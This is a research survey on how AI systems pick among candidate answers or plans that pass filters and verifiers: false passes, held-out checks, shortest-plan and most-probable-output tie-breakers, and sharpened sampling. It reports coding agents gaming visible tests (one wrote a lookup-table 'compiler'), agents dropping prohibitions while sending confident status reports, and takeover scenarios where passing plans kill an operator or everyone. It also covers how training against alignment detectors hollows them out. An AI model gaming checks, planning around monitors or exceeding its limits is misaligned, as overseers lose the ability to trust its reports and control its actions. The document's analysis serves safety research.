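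A system can also ask several judges about each answer and accept it if most of them approve. This works well when judges make independent mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight language-model judges and 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Suppose six of the eight judges accept a wrong answer, and the system picks a judge at random for each call. A single call accepts the answer 75% of the time, while a majority vote over nine calls accepts it 95% of the time.

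Adding more judge calls lowers the ceiling on success if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and that of right answers by 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though actual success hardly changed. On GPQA, the extra calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

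A verifier that makes different mistakes from the answering model may be more useful than one that makes similar mistakes. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested verification on questions about videos and found it worthwhile only if the pool of candidate answers left room for improvement and the verifier was both clearly stronger than the answering model and from a different model family.

### Do stronger models produce more false passes?

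Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and they found that this rate is higher for weaker models. Iyengar uses the same term for the share of wrong answers that the tests accept, and reports that on HumanEval this rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this result as a replication, although it measures a different fraction.

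Both findings can be true at once. Suppose two models write 100 solutions each, and the tests accept every correct one.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong solutions | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 3 | 3 |
| Share of wrong solutions that pass | 3% | 30% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 23% | 3% |

The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. This is plausibly because many of a weak model's programs fail in obvious ways, while a strong model's remaining mistakes occur on unusual inputs that short tests don't cover.

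The last row gives the risk of carrying out one accepted plan. The row above it shows how much protection the filter adds, which can shrink as the planner improves. A filter that stopped 97% of a weak planner's bad plans might stop only 70% of a strong planner's. The strong planner would still be safer overall if it produced few enough bad plans, but a designer can't assume the filter will work as well as it did before.

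For verifiers that give scores, part of this effect comes from where the designer sets the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. With a separate threshold for each Llama model that let through 90% of its correct answers, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about what chance would give. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so the designer would need better tests.

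### Keeping some checks out of the search

A designer can also withhold some checks until the system has chosen its plan. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post on LessWrong, proposes describing a goal in many overlapping ways, using some of the descriptions to find a plan and the rest to test it. The post borrows this idea from machine learning, where developers hold back some data to see whether a model has learned a general pattern or merely memorized its examples.

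In one of its examples, an AI has to put hot coffee on somebody's desk within five minutes. The held-out checks test whether the building's energy and water use stays normal, there are loud noises, the number of people in the house stays the same, and the plan uses the kitchen kettle. An ordinary way of making coffee passes all of these without being designed to. If the plan fails, the AI shuts down and the designers rethink the goal.

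*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, explains why passing a check is stronger evidence of alignment when a system wasn't trained to pass it. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's AI systems are aligned, meaning they have the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the laboratory trains systems independently until one passes, the result is a random draw from the systems that pass. The test's precision is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), so the system has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the laboratory trains a system to pass, and a misaligned system needs only a small change to do so, the chance probably stays near 10%.

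An unseen check can also partly make up for choosing a top-scoring answer. In the earlier example, two of the ten top-scoring answers were correct. If a new check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a top-scoring answer that passes it is correct 69% of the time instead of 20%. This assumes that top-scoring wrong answers are no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the new check.

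*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a held-out check can reveal. Coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature separately, but hidden tests used the same features together. Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests with each of three search methods. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

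Keeping the version with the best visible score gave the largest gap for OpenAI's agent Codex, but not for another agent, OpenCode. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. When almost every candidate nearly passes the visible tests, the scores are little help in telling which one works.

Training on a check is sometimes better than withholding it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about misalignment detectors, points out that the final odds also depend on how many good systems the training produces. In the example above, the odds of alignment start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made it worthless as evidence but raised the starting odds to 2 to 1, the laboratory would have a 67% chance of an aligned system.

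The reply also questions whether the attempts are independent, since all the training ideas may come from the same people and share the same flaw. Suppose it is equally likely that 19% of their ideas work and that 1% do. A system that passes the test on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. But if ten systems fail and the eleventh passes, the probability that it is aligned is only about 25%, because the failures suggest that few of the ideas work. As with the programming exercises, a pass after many failures is less trustworthy.

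A held-out check also loses value if designers revise the goal after each failure until a plan passes, because they are then in effect using the check to search for plans. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* acknowledges this and describes a more serious weakness, which is that a planner with information about the check can plan around it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, work out how quickly held-out data become unreliable with repeated use. Suppose that for any procedure fixed in advance, the data give a misleading result with probability at most β. If the designer has already learned k bits from the same data, those bits could have taken 2^k different values, so the limit rises to 2^k · β. With β at one in a million, ten yes-or-no answers raise the limit to about one in a thousand. Twenty answers raise it above 1, so it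 no longer guarantees anything.

Held-out data lasts longer when the designer expects the answers. If a designer asks 100 questions and stops after the second failure, there are at most 5,051 possible histories instead of 2^100, and the limit is about 0.5%. Dwork and colleagues build on this with methods that reveal as little as possible, for example by confirming that a result holds up without giving the score. But their guarantees hold only if the held-out data is a random sample of the cases that matter. A list of checks on coffee-making is not a random sample of the ways a plan can go wrong, so it can miss a harm that nobody thought to list, even the first time it is used.

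## Choosing the shortest plan that succeeds

Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, and that these programs give different answers on untried inputs. An old way to choose among them is to take the shortest. A program that lists the examples and their answers grows with every example, while one that implements the underlying rule does not. Some software repair tools look for the smallest patch for similar reasons.

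*Learning functional programs with function invention and reuse* (2020) defines the best solution as the passing program with the fewest functions, and gives an example where several programs pass. A user wants [3,2,1] to become [1,2,3], and [5,4] to become [4,5]. A program that sorts lists does both, but so does one that reverses them. The user can rule out reversing by adding that [1,3,2] must not become [2,3,1].

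Without that extra example, which program is shortest depends on the language. In Python, reversing a list x takes seven characters (`x[::-1]`) and sorting it takes nine (`sorted(x)`). In Haskell, with the standard list library loaded, reversing takes seven (`reverse`) and sorting takes four (`sort`). If the user wanted the list sorted, choosing the shortest passing program would therefore give the right result in Haskell but not in Python.

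### What "shortest" means

The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a programming language U, the complexity K_U(x) of a plan x is the length in bits of the shortest program in U that prints x. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* turns complexity into a probability by giving a hypothesis of K bits the weight 2^(−K). Applied to plans, this weighting favors those with shorter programs but doesn't rule out the rest.

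Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Here c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages U and V. This bound reassures theorists who study very long strings, but it helps little with a tie-breaker. If c is 1,000 bits, a new language could make one plan 1,000 bits longer and its rival 1,000 bits shorter. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the plans differ by more than 2,000 bits, and two plans for the same task may differ by ten. As *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes, for any given sequence there is some machine that makes it as simple as possible.

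*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests making prediction less dependent on the choice of language by putting a large body of background knowledge before the data. But background knowledge also shortens powerful plans. A planner that already has the chemistry literature may need only one line to specify how to make a dangerous compound.

The choice of language can do more harm to an agent than to a predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that changing the language adds only a limited number of errors to a predictor's total, but shows that AIXI has no such guarantee. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights possible worlds by simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, and some choices of language make it misbehave drastically. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake and can adjust, but an agent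 that wrongly expects disaster behind a door may never open it, and so never learn that it was wrong.

Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, because some short programs run forever and no procedure can identify all of them. Chan and Cotterell stop each candidate program after a time limit. A system looking for the shortest plan would have to do something similar.

Several plans may tie for shortest. *Synthesis of Data Completion Scripts using Finite Tree Automata* (2017) describes a system that picks the smallest passing program and breaks ties with a hand-written score, which favours more general conditions. Length alone also doesn't reliably pick the program most likely to do what the user expects on new data. According to *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019), developers often tune their rankings heavily to pick that program.

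### Short text, small effects and easy search

Somebody who asks for a simple plan might want one with a short text, one that changes little in the world, or one that a simple procedure can find. A plan can be simple in one of these senses but not in the others. On older Unix systems, the eight-character command `rm -rf /` erased every file the user had permission to delete, whereas instructions for replacing one cracked bathroom tile may fill a page.

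A short instruction can have vast effects because its length doesn't include the machinery that carries it out. The disk, the operating system and the routine for deleting folders inside folders all existed before anyone typed the command. Limits take extra text. "Copy this file to every computer on the network" is shorter than the same instruction with a list of three permitted computers, and an endless loop doesn't have to specify a number of repetitions.

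Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an agent that has to fill a cauldron and uses a self-replicating robot, which goes on to flood many inhabited areas. The robot needs only one design, however many copies it makes. Arbital therefore treats small effects as a separate aim. A *low-impact* agent tries to avoid all large effects, partly to avoid the bad ones. A *conservative* planner stays close to plans that people have already approved, so it would cook burritos rather than make them with nanotechnology.

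A designer who wanted both short text and small effects would need an exchange rate between them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) raises this difficulty for agents in general, since an agent's task and its side effects may be measured in different units. There is no natural way to decide how many extra bits of text are worth adding to a plan to keep a village from flooding.

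The simplicity of the search matters because a plan's text can contain a search. A table of the best reply to every chess position would not fit on any existing disk, but a program of a few hundred lines can define the table by following every line of play to its end. The same trick works for plans. Suppose a safety filter takes F bits to write. A program can list all possible plans in some order, run the filter on each and output the first that passes. If any plan passes,

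K(first passing plan on the list) ≤ F + c

where c now covers the instructions for the search. The limit holds even if the plan would fill a library when written out. On a hard enough task, the shortest working "plan" may therefore be an instruction to go and search for one, and the actions that follow depend on the order of a list that nobody arranged with safety in mind. (The search might also take longer than the age of the universe, which a measure of length ignores.)

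### A cheeseburger with 90% certainty

A commenter on Elo's *Open thread 7th september − 13th september* (2015), on LessWrong, proposed an AI that goes through possible actions from the least to the most extreme and stops at the first plan that achieves its goal. Another commenter replied with a story about an AI that takes the simplest plan.

Lawrence wants a cheeseburger, and any plan that gives him one with at least 90% probability is good enough. The nearest burger restaurant is closed, which rules out the AI's usual plan. The next simplest plan is to have a couple more computers do additional planning, without specifying any details. The AI tells them to maximize the probability of a cheeseburger, because this is slightly simpler to state than a cap at 90% and has no downside for the original goal.

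A few lines of Python show the difference in length. Suppose `plans` is a list of plans and `p` calculates the probability that a plan succeeds.

| Instruction to the other computers | Python code | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Find the plan most likely to succeed | `max(plans, key=p)` | 17 |
| Find a plan that is at least 90% likely to succeed | `next(x for x in plans if p(x) >= 0.9)` | 37 |
| The same, if the 90% test already has the name `ok` | `next(filter(ok, plans))` | 23 |

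Lawrence's condition accepts all three, since the plan most likely to succeed must reach 90% if any plan does. An AI that takes the shortest instruction picks the maximizer even if that instruction is shorter by only one character. The other computers then have no reason to stop at 90%, and they might buy the restaurant or guard the delivery route to raise the probability from 99% to 99.99%.

Choosing at random, with shorter plans more likely, would hardly help. If each character counts as eight bits and each extra bit halves the probability, the shortest capped version, which is six characters longer than the maximizer, is 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) times less likely to be chosen. But a language with a one-word command for "take the first acceptable plan" and no command for "maximize" would reverse the ranking.

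The maximizer passes because Lawrence's condition has no upper limit. Adding one creates a different problem, shown in *only optimize to 95*, an online discussion of a magic broomstick that has to become 95% sure that a cauldron is full. One reply describes an AI whose goal is to keep its confidence at exactly 95%. It destroys everything except the cauldron, shields the cauldron from outside influences and attaches a device with a slightly less than 5% chance of destroying it. The questioner had meant 95% *or more*, which removes the reason for the device but also removes the upper limit, so the maximizer passes again.

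Another option is to limit the cost. A commenter on the cheeseburger thread suggested that Lawrence could offer up to $10, and the AI would either find a plan within that price or report that it had found none. The commenter also saw that if the AI gets a free burger by tweeting at the company for a coupon, somebody still has to decide how much the tweet cost.

AI agents already lose limits when they shorten or pass on instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) looked at agents that work from summaries of their earlier instructions. In the failures it describes, the summary kept the objective but dropped a prohibition, and the agent then took the prohibited action while sending confident status messages. Losing the limit did not always lead to harm. On one content moderation task, one model still asked a policy lead before suspending five accounts, while another suspended them immediately.

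*AppSci-Bench* (2026) studied agents that delegate programming work to other agents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinating agent knew a detail that the programming agent needed but never passed it on. On a task about compliance review, these builds averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the others. None of these agents chose a plan because it was short, so the results support only the part of the cheeseburger story where a limit disappears on the way to another system.

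### Would a random short plan kill everyone?

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) imagines drawing a random plan from all those that could be written in some existing formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. He assumes we know only that the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer). He expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

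The filter here checks only for success, and the tie-breaker is a random draw weighted by length. Bensinger gives three reasons for expecting the draw to go badly. First, a task this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and eliminates threats. Third, humans are a resource, because their bodies, food and air are useful material, and also a threat, because they might build a rival AI.

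On this view, the danger comes from the task and doesn't depend on the AI having desires of its own. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes the same point in a dialogue, arguing that a system that only writes down powerful plans for people to carry out faces the same difficult search as one that acts for itself.

A reader of Bensinger's post objected that weighting by length doesn't by itself favour takeover plans. A takeover might leave more room for error, so many minor variations of it would succeed. But a full plan for taking over the world could be much longer than a modest plan that achieves the goal.

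Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a harmless plan works only if s bits of its text are right, and a takeover plan works only if h bits are right. The remaining bits can be anything. Each of these free bits halves the probability of any particular version but doubles the number of versions that work, so it makes no difference to the total. In the simplest case,

probability of a takeover plan / probability of a harmless plan = 2^(s − h)

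The takeover is about a million times less likely to be drawn if it needs 20 more bits to be right, and about a million times more likely if it needs 20 fewer. Bensinger's argument is a reason to expect a small h, since somebody with overwhelming resources can get many details wrong and still succeed, while the objection is a reason to expect a large h, since the takeover itself needs instructions. Neither side has measured s or h for any real task.

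Greater reliability can also give a plan only a small advantage. Knowing that a plan succeeded multiplies its weight by its chance of success. A takeover that raised the chance from 50% to 100% would gain one bit, which is too little to offset one extra word of text. It would gain about 40 bits if harmless plans worked only once in a trillion attempts, which could be realistic for a goal far beyond current abilities.

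The reader suspected that Bensinger was implicitly assuming an AI that maximizes its chance of success. If the AI instead takes the first plan that seems good enough, the result depends on which plans it tends to consider first, and that is an empirical question about its biases.

In the toy worlds of *AI Risk Demos*, however, the bad solutions are the simple ones that straightforward methods find, while good solutions are hard to discover reliably. A theorem also shows that reward-seeking policies can be simple. But a shortcut through a grid of a few dozen squares takes much less text to describe than a plan to defeat humanity.

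Another critic of such arguments asks how much more common dangerous plans are supposed to be than harmless ones. The ratio greatly affects how much protection a safety filter gives. Suppose a filter removes 99% of dangerous plans and keeps all the harmless ones. If there were 10 dangerous plans for each harmless one, a plan drawn at random from those that pass would be dangerous 9% of the time. If there were 1,000, it would be dangerous 91% of the time.

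Bensinger accepts that real AI systems don't draw plans at random, but expects their plans to be more like random plans than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans. Critics replied that any way of producing plans amounts to a random draw from *some* distribution, so the comparison means little until someone specifies the distribution. They also expect language models to learn human-like habits from human writing. Bensinger replies that a system can predict humans without being like one.

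### A tower of bricks

Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) uses a deliberately simple game to ask when harmful plans take over the passing set. An AI has to build a Lego tower next to a human operator by placing a brick on each of N steps. At every step it chooses at random:

- a normal brick, with probability 1/4
- a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4
- a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick, with probability p
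- nothing, with probability 1/2 − p

Safety training has reduced p to 10⁻²⁰. The system then draws from the action sequences that complete the tower, in proportion to their probability.

In one version of the game, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones. Each step then adds a brick with probability 1/2 + p, or 1/2 if we leave out the button. The probability that a completed tower involved no murder is

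(1/2)ᴺ / (1/2 + p)ᴺ = 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ

This falls to one half when N is about 0.35/p, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps, which Kwa rounds to 10²⁰. For a tower of 75 bricks, the probability of murder is less than two in a billion billion.

In the other version, the clumsy operator knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick, unless the AI has already killed him. A harmless success now requires a normal brick on every step, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. If the AI first presses the button at step k, it must place normal bricks on the k − 1 steps before that, but afterwards any brick will do, and so will pressing the button again. The probability of this is

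(1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ · p · (1/2 + p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Adding this up over all k and dividing by (1/4)ᴺ gives the odds of murder against no murder:

4p · ((2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1) / (1 + 4p) ≈ 4p · 2ᴺ

The odds roughly double with every additional brick.

| Bricks in the tower | Probability that a successful plan includes murder |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0045% |
| 60 | 4.4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

This is the earlier comparison of bits in another form. Pressing the button on the first step uses about 66 bits of improbability, compared with 2 bits for a normal brick. Each later step uses one bit less than it otherwise would, because the AI no longer has to avoid wobbly bricks. After about 65 steps, these savings make up for the extra bits used on the murder. Making p smaller only delays this. Kwa calculates that for a tower of 1,000 bricks, p would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to prevent it.

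The result holds under several changes to the rules. Kwa notes that the operator could knock over a wobbly tower only some of the time, and the result would be the same. If he does so for one wobbly brick in ten, the even point moves from about 65 bricks to about 830. The result depends on the harmful action continuing to make later steps easier. Kwa compares this to an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers, which gives it many more options for as long as the copies run.

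The general guarantee for a random draw from a filter doesn't distinguish between the two versions. Even in the harmless version, only one sequence in 2⁷⁵ completes a tower of 75 bricks, so murder on every draw would still satisfy the guarantee. A designer has to know whether harmful actions make the rest of the task easier, and can't learn that from the pass rate.

Kwa calls the model "mostly just interesting" because it leaves out the AI's goals, human oversight and the biases in how a real system chooses plans. The model also draws actions from a policy and doesn't rank plans by length. Choosing the shortest plan would probably spare the operator, because "Place a normal brick 75 times" is already a complete plan and adding the button makes it longer. In a language with loops, the plan also needs to specify normal bricks only once, so killing the operator doesn't save more text as the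 tower gets taller.

The most probable successful sequence is harmless too, because swapping one normal brick for the button makes a sequence 25 billion billion times less likely (a factor of 4p), whatever the height of the tower. A random draw usually picks a sequence with murder only because so many different sequences become successful once the operator is dead.

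## Choosing what a language model finds most probable

In the tower game, the most probable successful plan was safer than a random draw. With language models, the most probable output is often worse than a random draw. It may be useless even though sensible outputs together have nearly all the probability.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these:

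P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The last token is a marker that ends the output. Every additional token multiplies the output's probability by a number below 1, so long outputs have tiny probabilities even when each token is likely.

A designer might use *base-model likelihood* as a tie-breaker. This is the probability that a language model gives a plan before anyone trains the model to pursue a goal or searches its outputs for plans that achieve one. The most probable plan can be very different from an ordinary plan. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100. The coin lands heads between 50 and 70 times in about 97% of trials, and almost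 never lands heads all 100 times.

A filter may not help much. If it rejects every sequence with more than ten heads in a row, most sequences still pass, but the most probable of these have 91 heads. Tossing the coin until a sequence passes would give a typical result.

### Empty translations

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem years ago. They usually aimed to return the most probable translation, but there were far too many candidates to check. Translation programs therefore used *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations, such as ten, and extends them token by token.

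Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search for a model's most probable translation without missing it. Since adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

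Stahlberg and Byrne then excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the original sentence. For many sentences, the most probable remaining translation was only 30% to 50% as long as the original. As in Arbital's story of the nearest unblocked strategy, the rule had removed the worst output without changing the ranking that favoured it. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model was biased towards short translations.

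Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute at least part of the problem to the rule for choosing a translation. They drew random translations from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each to and from English. These samples matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, while beam search produced translations that were usually too short. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence. For sentences like those in the training data, between 7% and 29% had any empty translations among their samples, depending on the language pair, and those sentences had only about one each.

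A single random sample still scored worse than the beam search result, by up to 14 points on METEOR, another measure of overlap. So Eikema and Aziz tried *minimum Bayes risk*, a rule that draws 30 translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to all 30. This rule still picks the highest-scoring translation, but an empty translation scores very badly because it resembles none of the others. On new kinds of text, the rule beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and lost to it for German (34.4 against 37.1).

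Longer, freer writing has a related problem. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used beam search to continue web pages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got the same phrases over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Human text was less probable under the model, and its probability varied from word to word. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense instead, because there is a substantial chance of picking one of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens.

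At each step, their remedy, *nucleus sampling*, filters out all but the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then draws at random from that set. With p = 0.95, a token becomes at most about 1.05 times as likely as it was before filtering. These factors multiply, so an output of 200 tokens could become up to about 28,500 times as likely.

### Removing bad outputs, then taking the most probable

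In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) tried almost exactly the procedure in the tie-breaker problem. They excluded degenerate outputs and chose the most probable of the rest.

They argue that the top output can be bad even if a model has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A good abstract is the most probable output only if

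(1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ > ε/10

which requires ε to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a random draw gives a bad text once in a trillion times, but taking the most probable output gives one every time. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, a good one wins as long as ε is below a third.

The same arithmetic applies to a false pass. Suppose somebody asks for a program to free up disk space. Among the outputs that pass the filter, 99.9% of the probability is spread evenly over a million careful scripts, and 0.1% is on a one-line command that deletes the whole folder. A random draw picks the command once in a thousand times. Choosing the most probable output picks it every time, because the command is about a thousand times as likely as any single script.

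Taking the most probable output is safer than sampling at random when bad outputs vary more than good ones. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 1/10. A random story contains about ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 contains none, but the most probable story has no errors. (The paper gives the chance of no errors as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance of misspelling every word.) A harmful plan can therefore be the most probable output only if the probability of harmful plans is concentrated on few enough versions.

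In *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but asks what makes the most probable outputs bad and whether probable outputs can still be useful. The 2023 experiments were partly encouraging. An exact search found that the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences given to a Chinese-to-English translation model and for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts given to LLaMA-7B, a general language model. For two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the share fell to 16% and 7.7%, though some of their other most probable outputs only repeated part of the prompt or stated that there was no output.

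Yoshida and colleagues then searched the translation model for the most probable output of an exact length, up to 12 tokens. The outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant once the length was sufficient. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the top output was empty, the top 4-token output was "Four people died", and the top 12-token output was a complete sentence that also mentioned the tourist zone. An exact length works better than Stahlberg and Byrne's minimum because a minimum still lets the search favor shorter outputs. But the designer has to know roughly how long a good output is.

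For LLaMA-7B, they needed a broader filter and a faster, approximate search. They used a reward model to label outputs as acceptable or not, then trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished output whether the finished output would be acceptable. Beam search added the logarithm of this prediction to the output's log-probability. On 248 prompts, human raters preferred this method's outputs 55% of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time.

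This is good evidence that filtering fixes many bad top outputs. It is weaker evidence for choosing the most probable output after filtering, because the comparison was with unfiltered beam search rather than a random draw from the acceptable outputs. The filter was also strict, labelling 82.4% of the training outputs unacceptable, so it may account for most of the improvement.

### Drawing from a sharpened distribution

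Instead of taking the most probable output, a system can make a soft choice that favours probable ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each whole output to a power α:

P_α(x) = P(x)^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and as α grows the draw approaches the most probable output. At α = 4, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is the usual soft choice with log P(x) as the score and a temperature of 1/(α − 1).

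Sharpening whole outputs is different from sharpening each token, which is what a chatbot's temperature setting does. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 44% of the time, always in the same words, and by geometry 56% of the time, in two equally likely versions. With α = 2, sharpening whole outputs raises algebra's share to 55%, because 0.44² is more than 0.28² + 0.28². If the first token decides between the methods, sharpening that token lowers algebra's share to 38%, because 0.44² is less than 0.56².

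Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, so Karan and Du approximate the draw. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

min(1, P(x′)^α · q(x | x′) / (P(x)^α · q(x′ | x)))

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when starting from x. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. On MATH-500 this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

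The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The last row is the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole outputs | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

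Sharpening came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and beat it on programming, without any training or answer key. But sharpening each token, which takes much less computation, provided most of the gain.

Two follow-ups made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version with less than a tenth of the delay, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a sampler that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits. The original method scored 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points higher than mild token-level sharpening on MATH-500, but showed no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On AIME it also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

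In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that these programs draw from the sharpened distribution. In one run of the Power-SMC method with 64 candidates, the final candidates came from only six distinct beginnings. Talwar and colleagues concluded that the programs mostly search for probable outputs and keep the best ones they find.

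They then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully, with α = 4. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began giving answers too short to be useful. A version already trained to follow instructions scored 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.4% for sharpened tokens. As with beam search in 2019, the less accurate methods had avoided short outputs partly because they didn't closely match the sharpened distribution.

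### When more sharpening hurts

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out how the chance C of a correct answer changes as α rises:

dC/dα = C · (1 − C) · δ

Here δ is the average log-probability of correct outputs minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the sharpened distribution. More sharpening helps as long as δ is positive. Since the averages change with α, sharpening can help at first and hurt later. In the limit of sharpening, all the probability goes to the most probable output, whether or not it is correct.

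For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to each of ten correct outputs and 6% to one wrong output. The remaining 44% is spread evenly over 4,400 other wrong outputs.

| α | Chance of a correct output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 8 | 70% |
| 16 | 35% |
| 32 | 3% |

A little sharpening removes the thousands of improbable mistakes. Further sharpening favours the one mistake that is slightly more probable than any correct output. If that mistake were a harmful plan that passed the filter, mild sharpening would make the system look much safer on average while raising the chance of that plan, from 6% to 13% at α = 2.

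Karan and Du found that average accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at α = 4 and changed little between 2 and the highest values they tried. But the best α can differ widely between questions. Xiao and colleagues tested 20 MATH-500 questions and found that the model did best on one at α = 16, already answered another perfectly at α = 2, and did best on others at values in between.

Their program adjusts α for each question. It raises α when the more probable outputs also tend to agree with the other outputs on the final answer, and lowers it when they don't. With the same mathematics model, the program scored 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed α of 4. Some of that gain may come from the majority vote the program takes at the end.

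Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, explain why the same value of α affects some questions much more than others. At α = 4, a gap of 1 nat in log-probability between two outputs multiplies the more probable one's advantage by 20. A gap of 10 nats multiplies it by about ten trillion. The setting therefore has a mild effect on some questions and comes close to always choosing the most probable output on others.

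They weighted eight sampled answers per question as if α were 4, then took a vote. Compared with an equal vote, the score fell in seven of nine tests, in one case from 34.1% to 15.7%. In a typical case, the total weight on correct answers rose, but the weight on the most popular wrong answer rose more. Several moderately probable solutions may lead to the right answer, and sharpening can give a single more probable solution with a wrong answer more weight than all of them combined.

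Yang and colleagues got steadier results by weighting outputs by rank and giving all outputs in the top quarter the same weight, which limits how much one output can gain. The largest loss compared with an equal vote was about one percentage point. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes sharpening the reasoning mildly, adding up the support for each final answer, and then sharpening the answers more strongly.

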